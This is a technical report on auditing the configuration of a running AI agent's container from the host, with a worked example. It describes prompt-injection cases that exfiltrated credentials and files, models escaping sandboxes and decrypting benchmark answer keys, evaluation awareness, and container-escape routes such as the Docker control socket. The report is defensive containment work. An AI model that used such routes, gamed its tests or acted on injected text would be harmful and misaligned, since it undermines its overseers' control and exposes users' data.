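# Auditing the configuration of a running agent container from outside: what inspection can and cannot establish

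## What a container is and what the audit asks

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools that let it execute commands, edit files and use network services. Its operator, whoever runs the machine and is responsible for what the agent can access, usually confines those commands to a container. A container is a group of processes that share the machine's kernel (the core of its operating system) but have a limited view of its files, network and users. In a configuration audit, the operator compares a container's settings at one moment with a baseline, a written statement of what the settings should be. The operator can do this while the agent works, from the host, the physical or virtual machine whose kernel the container shares.

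Agents need confining because they compose their commands as they run, based on their goal and whatever they have just read, rather than following paths a developer set in advance as conventional programs do. *Securely deploying AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of a code repository whose README file contains unusual instructions. The agent may incorporate those instructions into its actions, which is called prompt injection. An agent also runs for a long time with access to a live command line, and Anthropic's *Hosting the Agent SDK* recommends running any such process in a sandboxed container.

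Other ways of controlling an agent are not reliable alone. A person can approve each command, but Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved roughly 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them. Developers can also train the model to resist manipulation. On one red-teaming benchmark, prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on single attempts, but around 5–6% of the time when attackers adapted over 100 attempts. Training also helps little when the bad instruction seems to come from the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into launching Claude Code with a malicious prompt. In 24 of 25 runs of that prompt, Claude sent the contents of a cloud credentials file to an outside address. A container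 without that file, or without a route to that address, would have prevented all 24, provided that it was actually configured as its operator believed.

### How Linux makes a container

A container engine, such as Docker, creates a container by starting ordinary processes and having the Linux kernel apply several separate restrictions to them. The kernel has no single object called a container. iximiuz Labs, a training site, describes Docker containers as "just processes" on a shared kernel. A virtual machine has its own kernel, whereas a system call from a container (a request to the kernel, for example to open a file) goes to the host's kernel, and a flaw there may let the program escape. Most important for an auditor, the restrictions are independent, so one can be missing while all the others are in place.

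A namespace gives a group of processes its own view of a resource that the whole machine would otherwise share. The Linux manual page *namespaces(7)* lists eight types, covering mount points, network devices and ports, process IDs, user and group IDs, the hostname, some of the channels that processes use to communicate, the root of the control group tree, and two of the system's clocks. For example, the agent's first process has ID 1 in its own process ID namespace but might have ID 48213 on the host.

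A control group limits how much of the machine's resources a set of processes may use. The kernel arranges these groups in a tree, and every process belongs to exactly one of them (Heo, 2015, *Control Group v2*). A 2 GB memory limit on the agent's group would apply to the total used by all its processes. Control groups keep a container from exhausting the host's resources, but Docker's security documentation notes that they do not prevent it from accessing another container's data.

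Linux divides the authority of root, the all-powerful user, into separate powers called capabilities. On older Unix systems, a process either ran as root and bypassed every permission check or was subject to all of them. With capabilities, a process can have the power to change routing tables and firewall rules (CAP_NET_ADMIN) without any of root's other powers. Some capabilities are much broader than others. CAP_SYS_ADMIN covers mounting filesystems and dozens of other operations, so many that *capabilities(7)* in the Linux man-pages says it can fairly be called "the new root".

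A seccomp filter is a set of kernel rules that limits which system calls a process may make. Docker's default filter is an allowlist that omits around 44 of more than 300 calls, including those that set the system clock. Time namespaces cover only the clocks that count time since the machine started, so a container that changed the date would also change it for the host. Setting the clock also requires the CAP_SYS_TIME capability, which Docker withholds by default. Such overlaps are common and helpful, but they also hide mistakes. An operator who accidentally switches off the filter may see no difference, because the missing capability still blocks the call.

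An access control profile lists what a program may do with files, the network and other processes, and the kernel enforces the list even against root. This is called mandatory access control, and the two usual systems for it are AppArmor and SELinux. In Docker's demonstration, a web server container runs under a custom AppArmor profile, and a root shell in it gets "Permission denied" when it tries to create a file in its own home directory. Where the host runs AppArmor, Docker applies the docker-default profile unless the operator chooses another or runs the container in privileged mode. An AppArmor profile can also be in complain mode, in which AppArmor logs violations but allows them.

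Bind mounts, by contrast, open the container up by making a file or directory of the host visible inside it. An operator may share a single project folder this way, or the host's entire root directory, in which case, Docker warns, the container can alter the host's files without restriction. Mounting only the control socket can be just as dangerous. The socket is the local endpoint through which the container engine receives commands, and by default Docker carries out any command from anyone who has access to it, as iximiuz Labs points out. One possible command starts a second container with the host's root directory mounted inside. An agent whose container includes the control socket therefore usually has root on the host, however strict the container's other settings are.

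### Requested, in force, and within reach

People who ask whether a container is safe tend to conflate three questions: what configuration someone requested when creating the container, what configuration is in force now, and what the agent can do with that configuration.

The container engine stores what the operator requested, along with the defaults it filled in. `docker inspect` prints this record. It is the easiest evidence to get, and many checks rely on it alone.

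What is in force is a matter of kernel state, the restrictions that the kernel applies to the container's processes at this moment. The operator reads most of it through `/proc`, a directory in which the kernel publishes information about every running process. Usually kernel state and engine record agree, but there are several ways for them to part:

- Capabilities belong to each thread of a process, so two processes in one container can hold different sets.
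- A process with enough privilege can join a namespace other than the one it started in.
- Root on the host can move a process to another control group, or change a group's limits, by writing to a file while the process runs.
- An administrator can unload an AppArmor profile or switch it to complain mode, and the engine record will still carry its name.

A running container can also differ from the files used to configure it. Docker's command-line client reads a custom seccomp profile when the operator creates the container and sends the contents to the engine. If someone tightens the profile file a week later, the old profile still applies to the agent inside until someone recreates the container.

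An agent's effects depend on more than its container. An agent that cannot directly access a file or a distant server may still get the result it wants by asking a service it is allowed to contact, which can be called indirect reach. Anthropic describes a case in Claude Cowork, a desktop product in which the agent worked inside a virtual machine and could send traffic only to approved addresses. One of these was Anthropic's own API, since the product cannot work without it. A malicious file in the user's workspace contained hidden instructions and an attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the workspace and uploaded them to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy that filtered outgoing traffic allowed the upload because the destination was on the approved list. Anthropic later took the view that approving an address grants access to every function the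 address offers. It fixed the problem with a second proxy that passes only requests carrying the virtual machine's own session token.

A configuration audit shows what someone requested, what is in force, and where either departs from the baseline. It shows much less about what the agent can reach indirectly. It can list the services that the container may contact, which is a necessary start, but what those services will do for the agent depends on their own code and permissions. An audit of the Cowork machine's settings would have found nothing out of place. A comparison with the baseline also would not have revealed the previously unknown proxy flaw through which OpenAI's models left an isolated test environment in 2026, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*.

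### The example container

This report uses an invented example throughout. An operator runs a coding agent under Docker on a Linux host that uses AppArmor. Each job gets its own container and its own directory on the host, here `/srv/jobs/42`, with a copy of a repository that the agent should edit and test. The loop that drives the agent also runs inside the container and reaches the language model through a proxy outside it. The proxy holds the API key and adds it to each request, so the agent can use the model without seeing the key.

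| Setting | Baseline | Purpose |
| - | - | - |
| User | 1000 (an ordinary user) | Keeps the agent from running as root |
| Root filesystem | Read-only | Protects the installed programs from changes |
| Bind mounts | One: `/srv/jobs/42` at `/workspace`, writable | Gives the agent its job and no other host files |
| Temporary storage | `/tmp`, held in memory | Provides scratch space that disappears when the container stops |
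| Network | One internal network; the only destination is the model-API proxy | Prevents other traffic from leaving the container |
| Credentials | None in the container; the proxy holds the API key | Leaves the agent no key to leak |
| Capabilities | All dropped | Removes the separate powers of root |
| no-new-privileges | Set | Stops programs from raising the privileges of the user who starts them |
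| Seccomp filter | Docker's default | Blocks risky system calls |
| Access control profile | `docker-default`, enforcing | Restricts access even for root |
| Resource limits | 2 GB of memory, 100 processes | Protects the host from exhaustion |
| Control socket | Absent | Keeps the agent from giving orders to Docker |

This configuration is close to the hardened one that Anthropic suggests for its own agents, with two differences. The workspace here is writable because the agent has to edit code, whereas Anthropic's version mounts the code read-only for an agent that only analyses it. The example also uses an internal network, whereas Anthropic removes the network and passes requests to the proxy through a socket file shared by the container and the host. With an internal network, more can go wrong and there is more to check.

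Some rows are harder to verify than others. The user number is a single value that the operator can read. "None in the container" covers every file and variable that the agent can see, and "the only destination" depends on the network and whatever else is attached to it, so no single field in the engine record is enough to verify either one.

### Who might be wrong or hostile

Anthropic sorts the risks of agents into misuse by the user, misbehaviour by the model and attacks from outside. An auditor also has to consider the people who build the container, because they can make mistakes without meaning any harm.

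The careless operator is probably the most common case. Someone mounts an extra directory to debug a problem, or starts the container as root because an installation failed, and nobody reverses the change. Errors like these usually appear in the engine record, where a comparison with the baseline will find them.

A partner can also misunderstand the specification. In 2026, Anthropic found three incidents among 141,006 of its evaluation runs. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes them to a misunderstanding with a testing partner that left the test environment connected to the internet. In such a case, each side may hold a different baseline and believe that the other shares it, so an audit against the partner's reading would find no discrepancy. More precise wording would help, since "no internet access" leaves more room for interpretation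 than a named network with one named destination. The risk of misunderstanding is also a reason to inspect the environment itself, whatever the contract specifies.

An agent can cause problems without malice. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, search a repository's history for the answers to a coding test, and recognise a benchmark and decrypt its answer key. In the company's experience, more capable models make fewer plain errors but are better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid. An operator should therefore expect the agent to find anything a colleague carelessly left open. The container also has to withstand the same commands when an outside attacker is steering the agent through injected text.

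An auditor also cannot fully trust the output of commands that the operator runs inside the container, because those commands may use files that an exploring agent could have altered. In the example, the installed programs are read-only, but `/workspace` and `/tmp` are writable, and a script or settings file in either could change what a command prints. The engine record and the kernel state are on the host's side of the boundary, so as long as that boundary holds, the agent cannot edit them to hide what it has done.

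## Reading the configuration without changing the container

An operator on the host can learn nearly all of a container's settings from the engine record and the kernel state, without starting a program inside the container. The engine record is a single document, but the kernel state is spread across many small files about individual processes, so the operator first has to identify which processes belong to the container.

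### From a name to a list of processes

For an example container named `agent-42`, the command `docker inspect agent-42` retrieves the engine's record of the container through Docker's API. According to Bump.sh's *Inspect a container*, a copy of the API reference, `Config` holds the settings that are portable between hosts, `HostConfig` holds those that depend on the host, and `State` describes the container's present condition. `State.Running` is true even when the container is paused, so the operator should read `State.Status` instead.

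The `--format` option prints single fields, as Sagar demonstrates in *Putting a Magnifying Glass to Docker with Docker Inspect* (2021). One field, `State.Pid`, leads from the engine record to the kernel state:

```
$ docker inspect --format '{{.State.Pid}}' agent-42
48213
$ cat /proc/48213/cgroup
0::/system.slice/docker-3f9c[...].scope
$ cat /sys/fs/cgroup/system.slice/docker-3f9c[...].scope/cgroup.procs
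48213
48290
51877
```

The host's ID for the container's first process is 48213, and `/proc/48213/cgroup` gives that process's control group. The group's path depends on how the host organises its groups. The group's `cgroup.procs` file lists the ID of every process in the group. If there are groups below this one, the operator has to read their `cgroup.procs` files too, because each file covers only its own group.

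An audit that stops at the first process is incomplete. In the example, that process is the loop that drives the agent, and the commands the agent runs are separate processes with their own entries. Each process also has a `task` subdirectory with an entry for every thread, as *proc(5)* in the Linux man-pages describes. These entries matter because some settings, such as capabilities, belong to threads.

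The `ns` subdirectory contains a symbolic link for each type of namespace a process is in, with text such as `net:[4026532801]`. According to the Linux man-pages, two processes are in the same namespace if their links have the same device and inode numbers. The operator can compare the network links of process 51877 and the container's first process to see whether process 51877 has moved to another network namespace. Comparing the container's first process with process 1 on the host shows whether the container shares the host's network.

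Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines, adds a step to finding the process ID. It groups containers into pods, and its pod object contains the requested settings, the name of the machine and the ID of each container, but no process IDs. The operator gets this object with `kubectl get pod agent-42 -o yaml`, logs in to the machine and passes the container ID to `crictl inspect`, a command for engines such as containerd. With containerd, the output includes the process ID, and the remaining steps are the same as under Docker.

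### Why the two sources can disagree

The engine record describes the container as a whole, but `docker exec` can start a process with different settings in a running container. According to Docker's documentation, the new process can run as another user, have environment variables that no other process has, and receive extended privileges through the `--privileged` option. None of this changes the `HostConfig` part of the record. The record's `ExecIDs` field lists the exec sessions now running, so the operator should look up the processes behind any entry.

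A process can also change its own configuration by creating a user namespace, which has required no privilege since Linux 3.8. Docker's default seccomp filter blocks this in a container without CAP_SYS_ADMIN. If the filter is missing, a new user namespace will appear in `/proc` but not in the engine record.

Docker and containerd create a container by passing a file called `config.json` to a lower-level program called a runtime. This file is a third description of the container, alongside the engine's and the kernel's. It spells out defaults that `docker inspect` leaves implicit, such as the full list of capabilities and the rules of the default seccomp filter. The Open Container Initiative's *Runtime and Lifecycle*, part of the industry specification for runtimes, requires a runtime to report an error and create no container if it cannot apply one of the file's properties. Edits to the file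 after creation do not affect the container. The file is therefore good evidence of how the container began if the runtime follows the specification and nobody has edited the file since.

When the sources disagree, the kernel state shows what restricts the agent now, and the engine record shows what will probably restrict it after a restart. Suppose an administrator notices that the example container has no memory limit and writes 2 GB directly into the control group's file. The kernel enforces the limit at once, but Docker's record still contains none. When the container restarts, Docker will set it up from that record, without the limit. The operator should therefore report the disagreement even if the value in force is the right one.

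### How much each command disturbs the container

Some common inspection commands only read. Others add a process that the agent can see, or stop the agent's work for a while.

| Method | Effect on the container | What the agent could notice |
| - | - | - |
| `docker inspect`, `crictl inspect`, `kubectl get pod` | None | Nothing |
| Reading `/proc/PID` from the host | Starts and stops nothing | Normally nothing |
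| `nsenter --net` | A host program uses the container's network | Connections and open ports |
| `docker exec`, debug containers | New processes, usually inside the agent's view | The processes and any files they change |
| `docker pause` | Suspends all processes | A jump in time, lost connections |
| `strace`, `gdb` | Stop the traced process repeatedly | Slower execution, unexpected errors |
| Checkpointing | Freezes the container and saves its memory | The same as for a pause, or a full stop |

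Reading `/proc` is safest when limited to the files that describe the process. The link `/proc/48213/root` leads into the container's filesystem, where the agent may control the contents. If a host program follows an absolute symbolic link there, it reaches the host's files, so an auditor working as root could open a sensitive host file and believe it is the agent's. Tools that read below `/proc/48213/root` should refuse to follow symbolic links.

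`nsenter` starts a program in namespaces that the operator selects. With `nsenter --target 48213 --net ss -tln`, the operator runs the host's copy of `ss` and sees the ports on which programs in the container are listening. The program stays in the host's process namespace, so the agent cannot find it in a process list. `ss` sends no traffic, whereas a test connection to an outside address would. If the operator adds the container's mount namespace, the command will use the container's programs, and its output will be as untrustworthy as that of any other command run inside the container. An open handle on a namespace keeps it in existence after its last process has ended, so a forgotten shell can prevent an old job's network namespace from being removed.

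An operator who uses `docker exec` often learns about the wrong process. `docker exec agent-42 env` prints the variables of the `env` process it has just started. These are based on the variables set when the container was created, and can differ from those of the agent's loop. The new process also counts towards the container's process limit of 100. If the agent lists processes, it will see one whose parent has ID 0, because the real parent is outside the container. A Kubernetes debug container leaves a longer-lasting trace, since its entry stays in the pod object until someone deletes the pod.

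Docker pauses a container with the kernel's control-group freezer. A process cannot detect or catch this suspension as it could a stop signal, but it can infer the pause afterwards, because clocks outside the container kept running and a request to the model API may have timed out.

Tracing can interfere with the program being traced. According to the Linux manual page *ptrace(2)*, attaching `strace` to a process that is waiting for an event can interrupt the wait with an error, and a program that isn't written to handle the error may behave in unintended ways. Reading the baseline settings does not require tracing. A configuration audit does not require checkpointing either. Docker's experimental checkpoint command stops the container unless the operator chooses to leave it running, and the saved memory may contain secrets that the operator must then protect.

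### Why it matters whether the agent notices

The disturbance matters most in an evaluation meant to measure how the agent behaves when it believes the task is real. Several studies suggest that models behave differently when they suspect a test, though the evidence is indirect. *SayDo* (2026) is a benchmark in which language models control simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which its reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation and 39% of those in which it did not. The two other open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when their reasoning showed awareness. This is a correlation, and the study found no systematic influence of awareness on outcomes. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation and that refusing might be the correct behaviour, but then poured the liquid as instructed.

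A visible inspection might give the agent such a clue. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that small changes in context, such as metadata, formatting or surrounding documentation, may shift this behaviour. A shell that the agent did not start is a change of roughly that size. However, the paper uses prompts optimised to induce awareness, and neither study tested an agent that came across an auditor's process, so they don't show how large the effect would be.

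Evaluators also have difficulty checking afterwards whether the agent noticed the inspection. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) searched the transcripts of a 1,680-sample benchmark run for words that suggest awareness. Most matches were ordinary uses of words such as "evaluator" and "simulated". The search could not cover encrypted reasoning or suspicions that the model never put into words. An evaluator therefore cannot conclude that an inspection had no influence just because the transcript does not mention it.

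The agent may know that it is in a container. In classifying transcripts for evaluation awareness, *Propensity Inference* (2026) did not count a model's knowledge that it was in a sandbox by itself if the system prompt had told it so. Inspection does harm when it gives the agent a clue that distinguishes the inspected run from other runs. If an evaluator cannot avoid `docker exec`, it is better to use it before the agent starts or after it finishes, or to use the same command on the same schedule in every run, including ordinary use.

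### What access the auditor needs

By default, any user on the host can read some of the files in `/proc`, such as `status` and `cgroup`. For others, including `environ` and the namespace links, the kernel applies an access check that it also uses for debuggers. The auditor's process passes the first part of this check if its user and group IDs match all those of the target, or if it has the CAP_SYS_PTRACE capability in the target's user namespace. Matching IDs are not enough if the target has marked itself off limits through its "dumpable" attribute or holds capabilities that the auditor lacks. Root on the host normally passes the whole check.

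In the example, the agent runs as user 1000. Unless Docker maps container users to different host users, that is also user 1000 on the host, often the first person who received an account. If the group matches too, that person can probably read the agent's environment without being root, which the operator may not want. The container's processes have no capabilities that would prevent this.

The operator can restrict such reading by mounting `/proc` with the `hidepid` option, which stops users from accessing the entries of other users' processes. The `gid=` option exempts one group from this restriction, and the manual recommends it over giving users root through `sudo`. Members of this group can read `status` for every process, which covers several rows of the baseline. Reading `environ` and the namespace links still requires passing the access check.

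On recent kernels, an auditor can read a process's environment with a narrower grant than CAP_SYS_PTRACE. Nakryiko's change to the kernel documentation describes CAP_PERFMON, a performance-monitoring capability, as an alternative that permits reading another process's environment and memory layout, but not its memory. Since the manual still specifies the debugger check for namespace links, an auditor with only this capability may be unable to compare namespaces. An operator can also forbid tracing without blocking audits. On hosts with the Yama security module, the strictest `ptrace_scope` setting prevents every process from attaching to another, but Yama does not restrict reading.

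Access to the engine record is the more dangerous permission, because `docker inspect` needs the control socket. By default, the socket belongs to root and the `docker` group, so an auditor who joins the group also gains the socket's power over the host, as Tenable's *1.1.2 Ensure only trusted users are allowed to control Docker daemon* points out. Docker supports connections over SSH or with TLS certificates, but these only restrict who can connect, not which commands they can send. Mounting the socket read-only in an auditing tool's container doesn't limit the commands either, because the restriction applies only to the socket file.

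There are better ways to give an auditor only what the audit needs:

- Root can run a fixed script on a schedule and save its output where the auditor can read it. The auditor then needs no access to the socket or to other users' processes.
- A small proxy can hold the socket and forward only the request that returns one container's record. It should not forward every read request, because some of them export the container's files.
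- The operator can run Docker in rootless mode, in which the engine has the powers of an ordinary user. Control of the socket then gives the auditor that user's powers and not root's.
- In Kubernetes, the operator can grant permission to read pod objects without permission to start commands or add debug containers.

I would choose the script for the example because it has the fewest parts and the auditor cannot change what it runs. Its output also needs protection, because the engine record includes the values of environment variables.

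### Taking a consistent snapshot

An agent keeps working during the audit. It may start a test suite between two reads, or its container may restart, and the operator would then combine facts about different processes. A simple procedure detects most such changes:

1. Record the container's ID, its start time (`State.StartedAt`) and the list of its processes, with the start time of each process from `/proc/PID/stat`.
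2. Save the complete engine record and, for every process on the list, the files in `/proc` that the audit needs.
3. Look up the container by name again, and read its ID, its start time and the process list a second time.
4. If anything differs, discard the result and begin again.

The ID shows whether `agent-42` is still the same container, since someone may have deleted the original and reused its name. A restart replaces the processes but keeps the ID, though it can be detected from the start time. The record's `RestartCount` field is less reliable because it may count only restarts since the engine itself last started.

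The operator should record a start time with each process ID because the kernel may give an ID such as 51877 to an unrelated program after the original process ends. runc, Docker's default runtime, likewise stores the start time of a container's first process next to its ID. Heo explains that `cgroup.procs` is unordered and can contain the same ID twice, so before comparing two lists, the operator should sort both and remove duplicates.

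A busy agent may start new processes so often that the two lists never match. The operator can try again while the agent waits for a reply from the model, when few commands are likely to be running. If that fails too, the operator can briefly pause the container to keep the process list from changing and read `/proc` from the host. In an evaluation, the operator has to weigh the benefit of pausing against the risk that the agent might notice the gap in time.

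Even a snapshot that passes combines settings read at different moments. A command can start and finish between the two lists and appear in neither. A process can also change while its ID and start time stay the same, for example by joining another namespace, and an administrator can attach the container to a second network without restarting anything. Saving the engine record and the `/proc` files twice and comparing the copies catches more of these cases, but not a setting that someone changes and then restores between reads. Pausing the container stops the agent but not the host's administrators, so settings can still change. According to *The /proc Filesystem* in the Linux kernel documentation, some memory figures are inexact even in a single read because the kernel updates them with a delay. The limits and privileges in the baseline do not have this problem.

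### When the host's /proc shows something else

The path through `State.Pid` works when the agent's processes are ordinary processes on the machine where the operator reads `/proc`. Several popular setups don't meet this condition.

Docker Desktop runs the engine inside a Linux virtual machine. `docker inspect` works as usual, but `State.Pid` is a process ID in the virtual machine, so looking it up in the host's `/proc` is a mistake. On a Mac the lookup fails because there is no `/proc`. On a Linux computer the mistake is easier to miss, because `/proc/48213` may exist and describe an unrelated program. `docker info` shows whether the engine belongs to Docker Desktop. If it does, the operator has to read `/proc` inside the virtual machine, for example from a separate privileged container that shares the virtual machine's process namespace. This adds nothing to the agent's container, but the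 auditing container has root access to the virtual machine, so the operator should remove it afterwards.

gVisor places a second kernel, written as an ordinary program, between the container and the host. It handles the system calls of the agent's processes itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the host. `State.Pid` leads to gVisor's sandbox process, whose `status` file shows the capabilities and seccomp filter of gVisor and not those of the agent. In the example, an auditor who compared these values with the baseline could reject a correct container or approve a wrong one.

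Kata Containers gives each container or pod a small virtual machine with its own kernel. The host sees the software that runs the virtual machine, but the agent's processes have IDs only inside the virtual machine. Similar sandboxes are also appearing for coding agents. *SideKernel* (2026) compares several for macOS, including Docker Sandboxes, and finds that configuration files and installed packages persisted in all five for which it reports results. The image such a sandbox started from may therefore be a poor guide to what it contains now.

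An operator can usually recognise these runtimes from the engine record. `HostConfig.Runtime` is `runc` in an ordinary Docker container and often `runsc` under gVisor, while a Kubernetes pod object may name a runtime class. An administrator chose the name, so the operator should also check which program the engine's configuration assigns to it.

Under gVisor or Kata, the audit has to cover two boundaries. The operator should check the outer boundary through the host's `/proc`, which shows what an attacker would gain by taking over the sandbox process or the virtual machine's software. For the inner boundary, the operator can read the engine record and `config.json` without disturbing the agent, but both record only the requested settings. gVisor's `runsc ps` command, run from the host, lists the processes inside the sandbox. To confirm their capabilities or namespaces, the operator generally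 has to run a command inside the sandbox, which disturbs the agent and may return output that the agent has altered.

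## Mounts, environment variables and credentials

After identifying the container's processes, the operator needs to find out which host files and secrets those processes can use. The example's baseline allows one bind mount, no credentials and no control socket. The operator can start checking all three with `docker inspect`, but its output isn't enough to confirm any of them.

### Mounts in the engine record

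The engine record has an entry for each mount under `Mounts`. For `agent-42` there are two entries, and the second is not in the baseline:

```
$ docker inspect agent-42 | jq '.[0].Mounts[1]'
{
  "Type": "bind",
  "Source": "/srv/shared",
  "Destination": "/shared",
  "Mode": "",
  "RW": true,
  "Propagation": "rprivate"
}
```

`Type` is `bind` for a path on the host, `volume` for a directory that Docker creates in its own storage area, and `tmpfs` for storage in memory. `Source` is the path on the host, and `Destination` is the path in the container. `Mode` contains options that the operator typed, such as `ro`, and `RW` is `true` if the mount allows writing. According to Docker's *Bind mounts*, a bind mount is writable unless the operator asks for a read-only one, so `true` may be the default rather than a deliberate choice.

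The host's file permissions still apply to a writable mount. Here, user 1000 owns `/srv/shared` on the host and the agent also runs as user 1000, so it can create, change and delete files there.

`Propagation` controls whether mounts added later on the host or in the container also appear in the other. Under `rprivate`, the default, they do not. Under `rslave`, if an administrator attached a backup disk below `/srv/shared`, the agent would see the backups, but the engine record would not list the new mount. Under `rshared`, mounts made inside the container also appear on the host. OKD, a distribution of Kubernetes, allows the equivalent setting only in privileged containers because it can damage the host's operating system.

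### One line of mountinfo

The kernel lists the mounts that a process can see in `/proc/PID/mountinfo`. There is an older file, `/proc/PID/mounts`, but it does not show which directory a bind mount exposes. This is the line for the extra mount:

```
$ grep ' /shared ' /proc/48213/mountinfo
1184 1167 259:2 /srv/shared /shared rw,relatime - ext4 /dev/nvme0n1p2 rw
```

The Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_mountinfo(5)* defines eleven fields:

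| Field | Value here | Meaning |
| - | - | - |
| 1. Mount ID | `1184` | Number of this mount, which the kernel may reuse after an unmount |
| 2. Parent ID | `1167` | The mount that this one sits on, here the container's root filesystem |
| 3. Device | `259:2` | Number of the device that holds the filesystem |
| 4. Root | `/srv/shared` | The directory of that filesystem that the mount exposes |
| 5. Mount point | `/shared` | Where the directory appears in the container |
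| 6. Mount options | `rw,relatime` | Options for this mount alone |
| 7. Optional fields | none | Propagation tags, such as `shared:5` or `master:1` |
| 8. Separator | `-` | End of the optional fields |
| 9. Filesystem type | `ext4` | Kind of filesystem |
| 10. Source | `/dev/nvme0n1p2` | Usually the device, for a disk |
| 11. Super options | `rw` | Options for the whole filesystem, wherever it is mounted |

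Field 7 can contain no tags or several, so a parser should look for the hyphen instead of counting columns. A mount with no tag is private, which matches `rprivate` in the engine record.

Field 4 is a path within the filesystem, and it matches the host's path here only because `/srv` is on the host's root filesystem. If `/srv` had its own partition, field 4 would be `/shared`, and the operator would have to look up device `259:2` in the host's `mountinfo` to find where that partition is mounted.

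A mount is writable only if fields 6 and 11 both contain `rw`. A read-only bind mount from a writable disk has `ro` in field 6 and `rw` in field 11, so a script that searches the whole line for `rw` would wrongly report it as writable.

The comparison with the engine record will turn up some extra lines that are normal. Docker mounts `resolv.conf` into every container to provide DNS, for example, and doesn't list it under `Mounts`. If the operator created `/tmp` with the `--tmpfs` option, its entry is under `HostConfig.Tmpfs`. Other differences deserve attention:

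- A bind mount includes any filesystems already mounted below its source. On kernels older than 5.12, Docker leaves these writable even if the bind mount itself is read-only. The engine record has a single entry with `RW: false`, but `mountinfo` has a separate line for each filesystem, with its own options.
- An operator can configure a Docker volume to expose an arbitrary host directory. Its `Source` in the record is still a path in Docker's storage area, while field 4 gives the real directory.
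- The source path may be a symbolic link. Field 4 contains the directory it pointed to when the container started.
- Two lines can have the same mount point. The later mount hides the earlier one, and the visible mount is the one whose ID is not the parent ID of another mount at that path.

Docker also ignores `:ro` on bind mounts for services, which are groups of containers that it manages across machines. An operator who asked for a read-only mount for a service should check field 6 to confirm that the mount is read-only.

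`/proc/PID/mounts` lists the mounts for one process at the moment the file is read. A process in another mount namespace has a different list, so the operator should read the file once for each distinct `mnt` link among the container's processes. To catch later changes, a program on the host can keep the file open. According to the Linux man-pages' *proc_pid_mounts(5)*, the kernel then notifies the program of each mount or unmount.

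### Which mounts are dangerous

A writable host directory is most dangerous when something on the host relies on the files in it. If a scheduled job on the host runs scripts from `/srv/shared`, an agent that can edit those scripts can run its own commands with the job's privileges. The approved `/workspace` mount carries the same risk. If an operator runs the finished project's build script on the host, code written by the agent may run outside the container.

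Lists of forbidden directories catch only the worst cases. *Sensitive host system directories should not be mounted on containers*, a rule from the monitoring company Datadog, follows the CIS Docker Benchmark and names `/`, `/boot`, `/dev`, `/etc`, `/lib`, `/proc`, `/sys` and `/usr`. The list omits `/srv` and `/home`, although people often keep SSH keys and cloud credentials in their home directories. In the example, `/srv/shared` is a finding because it isn't in the baseline.

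To find directories that several containers share, the operator can print the sources for all of them:

```
$ docker ps --quiet --all | xargs docker inspect \
    --format '{{.Name}} {{range .Mounts}}{{.Source}} {{end}}'
/agent-40 /srv/jobs/40 /srv/shared
/agent-41 /srv/jobs/41 /srv/shared
/agent-42 /srv/jobs/42 /srv/shared
```

A search for identical paths would miss a container that mounts all of `/srv`, so the comparison has to include parent directories.

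The shared directory undoes much of the separation between jobs. The agent in `agent-42` has no internet access, but it can pass files to and receive them from an agent that does. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes an experiment by Shapira and colleagues in which an agent's memory file linked to an online document that outsiders could edit. An outsider added instructions in the form of "holidays", and the agent tried to shut down other agents and sent unauthorised emails. A file in `/srv/shared` could have the same effect on any agent that reads it.

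Containers can also share data when they run at different times. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two tests that IBM researchers carried out on proprietary agent products in 2025. In one product, data stayed in storage from one container to the next, so one user might have found files from another user's session. An audit that compares only running containers will miss this. The operator should also check who empties `/srv/jobs/42` when the job ends, and whether a later job can receive the same directory.

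Host `/proc` and `/sys` mounts are harder to recognise because every container normally has its own versions. Writing to some files in these directories changes settings for the whole kernel. Docker makes some of them read-only and covers others with empty mounts, so an ordinary container has several lines in `mountinfo` for paths below `/proc`. If those lines are missing, someone probably started the container in privileged mode or turned the protection off. If the host's `/proc` is mounted at a second path in the container, its line has the same device number as `/proc` in the host's `mountinfo`.

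A device file gives access to hardware, and a disk's device file can expose every file on the disk regardless of the files' permissions. Operators usually add devices with the `--device` option, which Docker records under `HostConfig.Devices`, not under `Mounts`. A device file can also sit inside a mounted directory. A separate kernel filter controls which devices a container may use and will normally block such a file, but an operator who finds one should check the filter.

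### The control socket

Mounting the control socket read-only does not stop the agent from using it, and the same is true of an auditing tool's container. The software blogger amf3 demonstrated this without Docker. A small program listened on a socket, which amf3 also mounted read-only at a second path. A client that connected through the second path could still exchange data with the program. The read-only option only kept amf3 from deleting the socket or changing its permissions.

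Mounting a socket read-only doesn't stop a process from sending data through it, because sending data doesn't change the filesystem. In an old kernel commit by Howells, the check that refuses writes to a read-only filesystem covers only regular files, directories and symbolic links. It doesn't cover device files either, so a read-only mount doesn't protect a disk from writes through its device file.

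According to Debian's manual page, connecting to a stream socket on Linux requires write permission on it. With Docker's default permissions, an agent running as user 1000 couldn't connect to the socket unless its process belonged to the `docker` group. The operator can check this in the `Groups` line of `/proc/PID/status`. The mount would still be a serious finding, because one extra group number, or one process that someone starts as root in the container, would be enough to give the agent control of the host.

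Datadog's *Containers should not mount the Docker socket docker.sock inside them* fails any container that mounts a path named `docker.sock`, even read-only. It also fails mounts of `/`, `/run` and `/var/run` because they contain the socket. It exempts Datadog's own monitoring containers because they need the socket to work. These containers can still do everything the socket allows, so an agent that could control one would have the same power over the host.

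A search by name has gaps. An administrator can configure Docker to listen at another path, and containerd has a separate socket that is just as powerful. The operator should look up every path on which the host's container engines listen, then check whether a mount covers it. It is also worth searching the mounted directories for sockets and device files:

```
$ sudo find /srv/jobs/42 /srv/shared -type s -o -type b -o -type c
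```

`find` does not follow symbolic links by default, so the agent can't use one to redirect this search elsewhere on the host. In the example, the command prints nothing.

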